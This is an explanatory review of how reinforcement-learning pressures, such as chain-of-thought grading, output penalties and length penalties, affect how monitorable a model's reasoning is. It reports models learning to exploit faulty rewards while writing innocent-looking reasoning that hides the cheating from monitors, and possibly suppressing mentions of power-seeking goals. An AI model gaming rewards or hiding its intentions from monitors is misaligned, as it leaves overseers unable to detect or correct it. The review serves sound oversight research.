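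Baker and colleagues acknowledged that their program detected only one kind of cheating. If the pressured model had switched to other kinds, its behaviour would have improved less than it appeared to. After inspecting solutions, they judged the measure adequate. They also expected complicated cheating to be harder to carry out without writing about it in the chain of thought. The experiment therefore shows that strong, direct pressure can destroy monitorability on simple tasks, but the size of the effect doesn't apply to a frontier model whose training contained a little accidental pressure.

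Direct pressure doesn't have to reduce monitorability. Anwar and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on hard maths problems with a faulty answer check, and rewarded it for not alarming a CoT monitor. As in OpenAI's experiment, the model learned to write genuine-looking CoTs while exploiting the fault. They then added a reward for how much each CoT reveals about the output that follows it:

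Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | zₖ, x)].

π is the probability the model assigns, x is the prompt, z is the CoT of one attempt and o is its output. The average runs over the CoTs zₖ of all 16 attempts at the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT but only 0.2 on average across the group, Î is log 4, or about 1.39. If the output is equally probable after every CoT in the group, Î is zero. With this reward added, the model exploited the fault less and its CoTs became more transparent. A control run without the added term would end up less monitorable, so an investigator who finds direct pressure in a training run shouldn't assume it caused the drop.

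### A control run for a released model

Controls of this kind are rare at frontier scale, but OpenAI ran one after an accident similar to Anthropic's. In May 2026, it disclosed that some reward graders had been able to read the CoT during the RL of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the follow-up. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected. It did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts. Its evidence for that model was that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.

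Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accident probably did little harm, and estimated that the evidence reduced its concern by about 80 percent. But an unchanged monitorability score can't rule out every kind of damage. Redwood described a scenario in which the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts and the grader penalizes only those. With 1.5 percent of attempts affected, the grader would penalize 15 attempts per million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal and otherwise write as before. The score would stay the same, because the suite tests for other things.

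Redwood gave a probability of about 3 percent that the training had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar thoughts. A model with these mentions suppressed might still reveal a harmful plan in its CoT when it tried to carry one out. The greater loss to developers would be early evidence of the model's goals.

It is also hard to establish that the pressure was too weak to matter. OpenAI compared the grader that could read the CoT with versions that couldn't and had slightly different instructions, and found that access to the CoT made no more difference than a change of wording. But according to Redwood, wording alone could plausibly produce disagreements in 3 percent of cases, so an effect of the CoT in 1 percent of cases would go unnoticed. If the training involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guessed, that 1 percent could still cover 1.5 billion tokens.

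OpenAI had also deliberately trained models under CoT pressure to see how much pressure it takes to change a CoT. In all but one of these experiments, the pressure affected more samples than in any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, but pointed out that training could change others, such as rare mentions of bad intentions, at a different speed.

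An experimenter can make a null result more informative by adding a third version with deliberately strong pressure on the CoT. If the test suite can't detect damage from strong pressure, then finding none from weak pressure is little evidence that the weak pressure was harmless. Stating the smallest effect that the comparison could have found also helps. For example, with a standard error of 0.04, the experiment would often miss a drop of 0.08 or less. Redwood suggested measuring the average difference in reward with and without access to the CoT, then dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward. This indicates how much of the training signal depended on the CoT.

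### Pressure that comes through the outputs

A control run without direct pressure on the CoT usually keeps the rewards and penalties on the model's outputs. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that output penalties can also change the CoT. An earlier research note, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, had reported that penalising a property of the output was enough to suppress that property in the CoT, even when it was relevant to the task.

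Feedback spillover, in which training on outputs also changes the CoT, has two mechanisms. In parametric spillover, the model learns to write safe-looking outputs, and its CoT comes to look safe too because the same parameters produce both. In conditional spillover, the model learns which CoTs lead to safe-looking outputs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a bad-looking output loses 1 point. If a candid CoT leads to a bad-looking output 60 percent of the time and a guarded one 20 percent of the time, correct attempts earn an average of 0.4 points after a candid CoT and 0.8 after a guarded one. Training will therefore favour guarded CoTs, even though the grader never sees the CoT.

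Both mechanisms are visible in the mathematics of RL. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

(T + P) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(o | x, z)],

where T is the task reward and P is the penalty on the output, a negative number or zero. The two gradients are the directions that would make this CoT and this output more likely. Multiplying out gives a term P × ∇ log π(z | x), in which the output penalty acts directly on the CoT. This is conditional spillover. The term P × ∇ log π(o | x, z) is meant to change only the output, but it moves parameters that the CoT shares, which is parametric spillover.

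Each mechanism has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the term through which the penalty acts on the CoT, so only the task reward shapes the reasoning. "Mind and face" uses separate models to write the CoT and the output, so the same parameters no longer produce both.

Drori and colleagues tested these remedies in three settings and averaged every result over ten runs:

- **Terminal tasks.** Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer that it could find reliably only by reading the program that checked it. The penalty applied when the output mentioned doing so. The model kept giving correct answers, but its CoT mentioned reading the program less often. The two remedies together removed the spillover completely and kept the reward high.
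- **Factoring derivatives.** A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied when its output contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded form also vanished from the CoT. The two remedies together brought most of it back at the same reward.
- **Questions with hints.** Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random, so it could succeed only by using a hint. With a penalty on outputs that mentioned the hint, the CoT mentioned it much less often too. Each remedy alone preserved the mentions but lowered the reward, and with both together the reward was close to zero.

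The polynomial setting is weaker evidence of lost monitorability than the other two. The expanded derivative is a step in one method of solving the problem, so a model that switches to another method doesn't need to write it. Drori and colleagues accept that this is a change in how the model reasons and not an example of hiding something. In the hint setting, a correct answer proves that the model used the hint, so a CoT that leaves it out has lost relevant information. But the model didn't need to write about the hint to use it. The results are therefore compatible with the view that a model can't easily leave out reasoning that it needs to write down.

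Monitorability can also fall when training doesn't penalize how the output looks. Anwar and colleagues found that chains of thought could become obfuscated without any optimization pressure on them.

The CoTs in Yan and Hewitt's experiment mostly kept to the stated task even when the reward was faulty. To change this, they had a language model infer a description of the faulty reward from earlier attempts. They then trained new models with that description in half of the prompts and left it out at test time. The monitor's TPR rose from 0.18 to 0.85 on average, and g-mean² rose by 0.24, while the rate of violations fell only from 0.87 to 0.79. So a faulty reward doesn't always produce uninformative CoTs, and it also matters whether the model has a reason to write about the reward. However, the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with a correct reward, especially in the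 task where the models judged other models' responses.

### A cleaner control

These results suggest that a drop in the control run is not necessarily an ordinary effect of RL. In the worked example, the control fell from 0.80 to 0.65 without direct CoT pressure. If both versions included penalties on outputs, those penalties may have caused part of the fall, and the developer could have avoided that part. An investigator could make a worse mistake when the control falls as far as the original run, by concluding that training pressure played no role when the comparison rules out only direct pressure on the CoT.

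If OpenAI is right that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought received no significant direct grading, a control run without such grading would nearly repeat the original. It could not test Pachocki's suggestion that supervising a model's messages affects the reasoning around them. To test that, OpenAI would have to compare runs with different amounts of supervision on the messages.

One solution is to remove the pressures in stages. Suppose all the runs start at 0.80 and end as follows:

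| Version | Penalties on outputs | Pressure on the CoT | Final g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | No | 0.75 |
| Output supervision | Yes | No | 0.65 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |

Of the total fall of 0.30, RL on the task accounts for 0.05, the output penalties for 0.10 and direct pressure on the CoT for 0.15. Repeating the run that had output penalties but no direct pressure, this time with reward targeting, would show how much of the 0.10 came through conditional spillover. Repeating it with separate models for the CoT and the output would show how much came through parametric spillover. But if a remedy also ruins task performance, as the two did when combined in the hint setting, the comparison is hard to interpret because the resulting model no longer does what the original did.

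Baker and colleagues listed several less obvious pressures that a careful control would also have to remove or hold fixed:

- Developers may repair the training tasks in which a monitor caught cheating. Cheating that the monitor missed goes on earning reward, which slowly favours CoTs that don't reveal it.
- Users may see a summary of the CoT when they choose between two responses, so their preferences can reward reasoning that looks good in summary.
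- Supervised training before RL may include CoTs that are already hard to monitor, and RL can then reinforce them.
- A penalty on long CoTs may push reasoning out of the text.

Repairs to the environments are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the reward. In a frontier training run described in the same paper, OpenAI used alerts from a GPT-4o monitor to fix the environments as training went on. The monitor had access to the CoT and caught 95 percent of two widespread kinds of cheating, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI had no evidence that the repairs had harmed the CoT. To keep the runs comparable, the experimenter should apply the same repairs at the same step in every run, or make none until the runs are over.

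Supervised data needs the same care because, as Redwood Research noted, OpenAI too sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. Even if a control run's reward puts no pressure on the chain of thought, the run can start from a checkpoint that learned obfuscated reasoning from those outputs. The control and the run it is compared with then both inherit the problem, so comparing them will not reveal it.

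### What ordinary RL does by itself

Suppose a developer removes all of these pressures and trains only with RLVR. Would monitorability stay where it was? In the two frontier runs of OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, it rose early and then levelled off. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examined how far this depends on the training. It trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Separate runs used maths, code, science or instruction-following tasks, where the model has to satisfy explicit constraints on its response. Other runs mixed them. The average changes in g-mean² on science, code and general-knowledge tests were:

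| Training tasks | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The same algorithm produced very different results depending on the training tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on science even reduced monitorability, slightly on science questions and substantially on the code and sandbagging tests.

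The early gains are probably somewhat overstated. The study measured them at the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually be above the starting score even if nothing has changed. It then measured the later phase against that peak, which makes the later phase look worse. The differences between kinds of training data are more trustworthy than the contrast between the phases, because the results for every kind of data have the same bias.

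Adding instruction-following tasks at the end also seemed to help. With this last stage, Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.64 and the DeepSeek model at 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without it. But the last stage lengthened training from 800 steps to 1,200, so some of the difference could come from the extra training. A control run with 400 more steps on the other three kinds of task would show how much.

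Two further comparisons used the DeepSeek model and maths tasks. When the maximum response length in training rose from 4,096 to 6,144 to 8,192 tokens, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.34 to 0.29, although task performance improved slightly. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that models which reason for longer are more monitorable, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasons, while this study varied the response limit during training. Longer limits may have encouraged rambling reasoning that was harder to follow.

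Task difficulty mattered more. Models trained on easy problems scored 0.39 on average, and those trained on a mix of easy and hard problems scored 0.36. The average was 0.21 after training only on hard problems, which the model solved in at most half of its attempts. On maths tests, the score was 0.45 after easy training and 0.06 after hard training. The paper suggests that correct answers to hard problems are too rare for the model to develop consistent reasoning habits during RL. If a developer moves to harder tasks as its models improve, monitorability could therefore fall even without pressure on the CoT.

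Task performance and monitorability rose together in some areas of this study, but in others one rose as the other fell. Higher monitorability scores tended to come with more predictable text and with more attention to the prompt from both the reasoning and the answer. The paper identifies the increased attention to the prompt as a risk, because most of its tests put a hint there. A model could therefore score well by attending more to the prompt, without its answer depending any more on its reasoning.

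That dependence is what Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured. Their first measure cuts off the CoT after each token and asks the model to answer immediately:

CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens of its CoT, p_T is the probability after all T tokens, and JS is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the model had effectively chosen its answer before writing the CoT, pₖ equals p_T for every k and the CIR is zero. The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a second model gives the same answer when it sees only the CoT as when it sees both the CoT and the question.

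Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 puzzle-like tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR after training was below 0.1, so the CoT had almost no influence on the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where both ended up very low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, which suggests the model had learned to solve them internally. In one matrix task, accuracy improved while the CoT shrank to a vague plan.

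A monitor can still succeed when CIR is low, because a model could decide to cheat before writing anything and then describe its plan openly. But such a model depends less on its CoT, so the necessity argument gives less assurance that the evidence will stay in the CoT. Tasks on which the starting model had a higher CIR or sufficiency also tended to score higher on the same measure after RL, and a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before RL raised both.

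These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than Astra, and most of their tests were multiple-choice questions or puzzles. We can't use them to predict what a frontier RL run will do, but they show that ordinary RL has no fixed effect on monitorability that an investigator could look up and subtract from the observed drop.

### Why the starting model is a poor substitute

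A developer can avoid almost all the compute of a control run by comparing the finished model with the checkpoint from which training began, but this comparison assumes that monitorability would have stayed constant without pressure on the chain of thought.

Suppose a model's monitorability score starts at 0.50, and RL on a varied set of tasks would have raised it to 0.65. If CoT pressure cancels the gain, the score is 0.50 before and after training, and the pressure looks harmless. A control run without the pressure would reveal the loss of 0.15. OpenAI's evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking has this weakness, because a score that held steady during the affected stages might have risen without the pressure. Comparing scores before and after training can also overstate the harm from pressure, because very hard new tasks might have lowered the score on their own.

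The starting model may also not produce the cases needed for the comparison. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the model learned to cheat during training, so a TPR measured at the start rests on fewer and possibly different cases of cheating. The problem is greater if the starting model hasn't yet learned to reason at length, as with the instruction-tuned models that Yu and colleagues used. Its CoTs then differ from the finished model's for reasons unrelated to pressure.

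If a full control run is too expensive, the developer can start shorter runs from a checkpoint saved just before the suspected pressure began, some with the pressure and some without. These runs share the same base model, earlier training and tasks. However, they measure only the damage done during those steps and may miss damage that appears later. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the pressured model looked better than its control until about a quarter of the way through training.

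## Removing the length penalty

A control run without content-based rewards may still include a penalty on response length, so the developer has to test that penalty separately. If monitorability is higher without the penalty, the penalty did some harm, but the developer still doesn't know whether the harm came only from having less text or also from a change in what the model writes about.

### How the penalty enters the reward

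RL that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to be brief, because a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). The longer response costs the developer more to generate and takes longer to reach the user. Arora and Zanette warned in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) that even large technology companies might have to run reasoning models at a loss to match a competitor's offer.

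Their remedy reduces the reward for a correct response according to its length:

R = c × (1 − α σ(z)), with z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation.

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same question, so a response isn't penalised for being long when a hard question requires it. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

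Suppose the correct responses to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.4. A correct response of 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.89, a correct one of 5,000 tokens gets 0.71, and a wrong one gets 0 regardless of length. Training favours the shorter of two correct responses, but never a wrong one over a correct one. With α at 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to a set of maths problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by only 1 percent.

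Another type of length penalty is truncation, which cuts off any response that reaches a token limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used it in *DLER* and shortened outputs by more than 70 percent. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes LCPO, in which the prompt states how many tokens to think for and the reward depends partly on meeting that target.

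The value of α is a poor guide to how much pressure a model was under. Many RL algorithms divide each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question. If every response is correct and the rewards lie evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response ends up

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

standard deviations above the mean. α cancels out, so a penalty of 0.05 pushes as hard as one of 0.4 on those questions. Arora and Zanette left this step out because it made both length and accuracy fall sharply. A developer that describes its length penalty as small should therefore also disclose how the algorithm scaled the rewards.

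Removing a length penalty doesn't always lengthen the CoT. Most penalties count the tokens of the whole response, including the answer. In an ablation from *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly in the run without a penalty, while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Both grew in the run with the penalty. An investigator should check that the control's CoT is longer before concluding anything from its monitorability.

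### Choosing the baseline

Setting α to 0 gives the control run. The original model is a poor substitute because RL without a length penalty can also change monitorability, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found, and can shorten responses. Arora and Zanette saw responses shorten on two maths tests, and suspected this was because their models had never been through RL or because the training problems were too easy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found the same in RL with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and adding a penalty shortened the responses further. Such a limit truncates long responses, so a control run with a tight limit still has some length pressure.

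*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026) compressed the CoTs of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to several degrees and tested the models with planted hints. It also trained a suitable control with the same rewards for correctness and format but no length penalty. According to secondary coverage, detection fell from 69 to 49 percent for the 14B model and from 60 to 48 percent for the 4B model.

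How much of the drop can be attributed to the penalty depends on whether the higher figures belong to the controls or to the original models. If they belong to the controls, the penalty lowered detection by 20 points in the larger model and 12 in the smaller. If they belong to the original models, the penalty's effect could be smaller or larger. For example, if the larger model's control scored 60 percent, RL would account for 9 of the 20 points and the penalty for 11. If the control scored 75 percent, RL would have raised detection by 6 points and the penalty would have lowered it by 26. Until the baseline is clear, the figures are evidence only about penalised training as a whole.

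### Two studies of compressed models

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to give shorter responses, using 200 steps of RL with a length penalty on difficult science questions. The penalty applied only when all eight responses to a question were correct. In that case, responses up to the median length lost nothing, and the longest lost the full point it had earned.

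A language model rated each CoT from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and on legibility (whether a person can follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

| | Original model | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median CoT length, science (tokens) | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Monitorability, science | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
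| Monitorability, general knowledge | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Monitorability, competition maths | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Accuracy, competition maths | 78% | 61% | 59% |

The score fell on all three tests, including two that the model had not trained on. The first hundred training steps shortened the median CoT on science questions by 366 tokens. The second hundred shortened it by only 85 but reduced the score by almost as much. A likely reason is that the early cuts removed mostly repetition and the later ones removed reasoning that a reader needs.

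The comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the RL. The score also doesn't directly measure whether a monitor catches misbehaviour. A CoT that skips a routine calculation loses coverage even if a monitor can easily fill the gap. Because accuracy in competition maths fell by 19 points, some of the loss may come from worse reasoning rather than from shorter accounts of equally good reasoning.

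*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used g-mean² and found that the damage depends on what the monitor is looking for. On a sycophancy test, no model trained for efficiency scored more than 0.08 below the model it was trained from, although some CoTs were up to 70 percent shorter. On tests with cues that trigger cognitive biases, monitorability fell, but only under heavy compression. In some models, the shortened CoT no longer mentioned the cue.

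The drop in monitorability depended more on how far training had compressed a model's average CoT relative to the original model than on the CoT's final length, even though a shorter CoT has less room to mention a cue. The correlation between compression and the drop was 0.68. A model that went from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 would therefore tend to lose more monitorability than one that went from 1,200 to 1,000, although both now write the same amount. This is a problem for any comparison of two models at equal length, such as OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol, because training may have compressed one model's CoT heavily and the other's very little.

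### A study that found the opposite

*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a blog post by Luc Feron and a co-author, reports that penalised models became more open about hints. They trained Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano on 2,400 maths problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward with several penalty strengths, including zero. They shortened Qwen3-4B's output to about 15 percent of its original length.

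They then asked 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. A language model judged a CoT faithful if the hint appeared in it as a reason for the answer. The share of faithful CoTs rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. It also rose roughly in line with how much training had shortened the model's CoTs on a separate maths test.

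According to the post, Arora and Zanette found that a length penalty makes models less faithful. Their test searched the CoT for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so it counted any mention of the hint as faithful. The post used a stricter judge, which didn't count a CoT if the model mentioned the professor's opinion and then decided to reason independently. In the post's tests of Arora and Zanette's own models, faithfulness by this stricter standard rose with the penalty. A keyword search, with the hint in the right place in the prompt, reproduced their earlier figures within the margin of error for all but one model.

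Both findings can be true of the same transcripts. Suppose that out of 100 switched answers, the original model mentions the hint in 80 and relies on it openly in 30, while the penalised model mentions it in 60 and relies on it openly in 45. A monitor that flags every mention would catch fewer switched answers from the penalised model, while one that flags only open reliance would catch more. An investigator should settle which standard the monitor applies before assessing the penalty's effect.

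The post's faithfulness rate is also narrower than a monitorability score. It leaves out answers that the hint didn't change, so it can't measure false alarms. It includes answers that switched by chance, so a length penalty that made answers more or less stable could change the rate even if the model stayed equally open about using the hint.

A second test supports the post's conclusion. The researchers asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input, then reversed the question to cancel out any bias towards yes or no. Where the original CoT had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to answer that it had used it. This was still true when both models read the same CoT, written by the original model, so the penalty had changed more than the CoT text.

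The post found no critically bad side effects overall, but the result of one coding test is concerning. The model had to turn one part of a program into a separate function and return the complete code. The most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B often stopped early and left out later parts that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the program so that a later part needed an edit, performance recovered fully. A language model that read the CoTs could not tell when code would be missing, because Qwen3-4B did not write about the decision.

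This test is closer than the hint test to what a monitor does in practice, because the monitor has to predict a shortcut from the reasoning. But it can't show that the penalty made shortcuts harder to detect, because the penalty also produced the shortcuts. A fair comparison would need enough omissions from the unpenalised model to see whether its CoT discloses them.

### When a penalty conflicts with the task

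A framework from safety researchers at Google DeepMind offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. It divides the reward in training into an output reward, which depends only on the final answer or action, and a CoT reward, which depends only on the reasoning text. The effect on monitorability depends on how the two fit together:

- They are aligned if writing a high-scoring CoT also makes the model do the work that leads to a good output. A reward for logically sound steps in a proof is an example.
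- They are orthogonal if the model can write a high-scoring CoT that also describes honestly how it gets a good output. A reward for writing in capital letters leaves the model free to announce in capitals that it is going to cheat.
- They are in conflict if no high-scoring CoT can describe the computation that the output reward calls for. This happens when a model earns reward by cheating and loses reward for writing about cheating.

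The framework assumes that a model's CoT starts out transparent and contains the important steps. Rewards in conflict force the model to stop writing its CoT this way, while the other two kinds let it continue.

The researchers tested the framework on two tasks, using both ordinary RL and a version in which the model learns from examples in its prompt. In the first task, the model inserted a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about backdoors. In the second, the model followed a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about coins. A length penalty on the coin task led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. On both tasks, monitorability fell under the rewards the researchers had classified as in conflict and stayed high under the others. Rewards in conflict were also considerably harder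 to train on.

Which of these classes a length penalty falls into depends on how short it pushes the CoT and how much the model needs to write down. Suppose a model has to track 30 coin flips and needs about 10 tokens to record each one in plain English, or 300 in total. A penalty that pushes the CoT towards 400 tokens is orthogonal because a clear account fits, but one that pushes it towards 60 is in conflict because it leaves only two tokens per flip. The same penalty could also be harmless on easy problems and harmful on hard ones.

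This explains part of the difference between the studies. CoTs for maths problems contain a lot of repetition and second-guessing. According to the blog post, Arora and Zanette's penalty reduced the average number of times a model backtracked on one maths test from about 19 to 6 per answer. A model can cut this material and still write down every step it needs. Mentioning a hint takes only a few words, so one would expect damage mainly under heavy compression, as the efficiency study found for cognitive biases.

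But the framework doesn't fully reconcile the results. Under the framework, orthogonal rewards should leave monitorability unchanged, so it doesn't explain why faithfulness rose in the blog post's experiment. It also deals mainly with reasoning that the model has to do in its CoT. A hint can change the model's answer without being mentioned there, so a length penalty could remove the mention without any conflict between the rewards. Finally, the framework classifies the rewards on the training tasks, while the hint tests measure what happens on other tasks. A penalty that was harmless in maths could teach the model to write less in general, which could reduce monitorability on other tasks.

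An experimenter could test this explanation by asking people to write the shortest CoT for each task that still makes the reasoning clear, then training models with length targets above and below that length. If the framework is right, monitorability should stay roughly level until the target drops below that length, and then fall. If it declines steadily from the start, or falls just as much on tasks where the target is still well above that length, the penalty must reduce monitorability in some other way.

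### Separating length from everything else

Comparing a penalised model with its control gives the total effect of the penalty. To find out how much of that effect is due to length, the investigator needs to estimate how monitorable the control would be if it wrote as little as the penalised model.

One way is to reweight the control's results. Suppose the monitor catches 80 percent of the misbehaviour in the control's long CoTs and 50 percent in its short ones. For the penalised model it catches 70 and 45 percent. Long CoTs account for 80 percent of the control's misbehaviour and 20 percent of the penalised model's. Then

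control: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

control with the penalised model's lengths: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.56

penalised model: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50.

The TPR fell by 0.24. The change in CoT lengths accounts for 0.18 of this, and the remaining 0.06 is a difference between CoTs of similar length.

The blog post made this calculation for Qwen3-4B. If the penalty had only made the model produce more of the short responses it already gave, faithfulness would have risen by about 41 percent of the observed amount. The other 59 percent was a difference in faithfulness between responses of similar length. The calculation compared against the original model's responses, so part of the 59 percent could come from RL on maths problems in general rather than the penalty. The researchers cautioned that they had only ruled out length as the full explanation, and had not shown that it explained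 any of the rise.

Anwar and colleagues adjusted for length with a formula when they measured CoT controllability. A short CoT has fewer opportunities to break an instruction, so compression raises compliance almost automatically. Earlier work had found that compliance changes with length L roughly as L^−0.368. After 200 steps of compression, compliance had risen from 3.17 to 9.05 percent. Adjusted to the original median of 681 tokens, it was

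9.05 × (681 / 230)^−0.368 = 6.07 percent.

About half of the increase remained, which would mean that the penalty increased controllability as well as shortening the text. But the exponent is an average from other models and may not fit one that has had compression training.

### Why matching on length can mislead

These adjustments assume that the penalised model and the control write CoTs of a given length in similar circumstances. They usually don't, because length also depends on the question.

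Suppose that for both models the monitor catches 90 percent of the misbehaviour on hard questions and 50 percent on easy ones, so the penalty has not affected monitorability. The control writes 4,000 tokens on hard questions and 1,000 on easy ones. The penalised model writes 1,000 on hard questions and 300 on easy ones. An investigator who selects the CoTs of about 1,000 tokens will compare the penalised model's hard questions with the control's easy ones, and wrongly conclude that the penalty raised the TPR from 50 to 90 percent.

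The same mistake can hide a real drop in monitorability. If the penalty had cut the TPR on hard questions from 90 to 60 percent, the penalised model would still look better at 1,000 tokens, with a TPR of 60 percent against 50. The blog post sorted responses by length but didn't match them by question, so some of the rise it found at equal length could have come from this kind of selection.

Comparing the models on the same questions helps, but doesn't remove the problem. If both models wrote 1,000 tokens on a question, that length may be normal for the penalised model but unusually short for the control, perhaps because the control reached the answer early or was already going to follow the hint. The two CoTs would then come from different situations even though the question and the length are the same.

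This selection may also explain why two findings about length seem to disagree. OpenAI found that monitorability rises as models reason for longer. In the blog post, faithfulness peaked within about the same range of lengths for all versions of the model. OpenAI varied the effort setting, which changes how long a model reasons about the same questions. The post compared responses whose lengths differed for any reason, including the difficulty of the question and how often the model switched between two answers.

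OpenAI's method shows the effect of length better because the evaluator sets the effort. Suppose a control scores 0.80 at its usual 4,000 tokens and 0.70 when a lower effort setting cuts this to 1,000. If the penalised model scores 0.62 at 1,000 tokens, length explains 0.10 of the 0.18 drop and something else explains the other 0.08. This assumes that low effort and a penalty shorten reasoning in the same way, which they may not. Low effort might make a model stop sooner, while a penalty might teach it to write in fragments.

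An effort setting also lets developers compare ways of saving money. In OpenAI's study, a smaller model at high effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. OpenAI called the additional computing cost a monitorability tax. A developer could likewise compare a penalised model with an unpenalised one at low effort. If the unpenalised model is just as cheap and accurate but easier to monitor, the penalty is hard to justify.

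### Changing the length by experiment

Experimenters can separate length from other effects more reliably by setting the length themselves, so that it doesn't depend on the question or on what the model would have written.

The easiest version is to truncate the control's CoT for each question to the length that the penalised model used, and give the monitor only the part that is kept. Suppose the control's full CoTs score 0.80, its truncated ones 0.55 and the penalised model's complete ones 0.65. The penalised model's CoTs then contain more useful evidence than the same length of text from the start of an ordinary CoT. If they scored 0.40 instead, the penalised model would have lost more monitorability than truncation can explain.

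Truncation is a harsh comparison, though, because it always removes the end of the CoT, where a model often settles on its answer. The control's answer also depends on reasoning that the monitor no longer sees. Making the control answer immediately after the cut avoids this second problem, but the control may then behave differently, and if it stops cheating, the monitor has no cheating to detect.

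Another option is to have a second model shorten the text. *OwlSight* (2026) tested a monitor this way, using a DeepSeek model to shorten each CoT and checking that the answer and key reasoning steps remained. Thedegree of compression was chosen at random for each transcript, so it was unrelated to task difficulty. Because the behaviour also stays the same, this method isolates the effect of shorter text on the monitor. But the rewriting is designed to preserve the key steps, whereas a length penalty preserves only what helps the model earn reward. If a monitor performs well on the rewritten CoTs and badly on the penalised model's, the penalty has probably removed evidence that the rewriting would have kept.

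Random token budgets change the length of the model's own reasoning. The experimenter assigns each question a budget, such as 500, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens, by lot and tells both models to keep to it. Because chance decides the budget, hard and easy questions are equally common at every length. The results might look like this:

| Token budget | Control, g-mean² | Penalised model, g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
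| 500 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

If the control normally writes 4,000 tokens and the penalised model 1,000, the total drop is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Cutting the control from 4,000 to 1,000 tokens accounts for 0.14 of that drop. The other 0.06 appears at every token budget, so giving the penalised model more tokens would not recover it.

The experimenter should group the responses by assigned budget, even where a response didn't stay within it. Grouping them by actual length would bring back the selection problem, because models are most likely to overrun on hard questions. If the models mostly don't follow their budgets, the experiment can't answer the question. Training them to do so with LCPO adds a length term to the control's reward, which puts the control under length pressure too. It would be better to give both models the same brief training on budgets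 after the main runs, although this could reduce the difference between them.

These methods show whether the penalty did more than shorten the text, but not what else it did. Comparing two kinds of penalty can help identify the other effects. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on the whole response cut reasoning by more than 56 percent on average. The paper's own method penalizes steps of low importance, and in one comparison it reduced the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens without losing accuracy. If importance means how much a step helps the model reach the right answer, a remark about a hint or a doubt about the user's request could be among the first steps removed.

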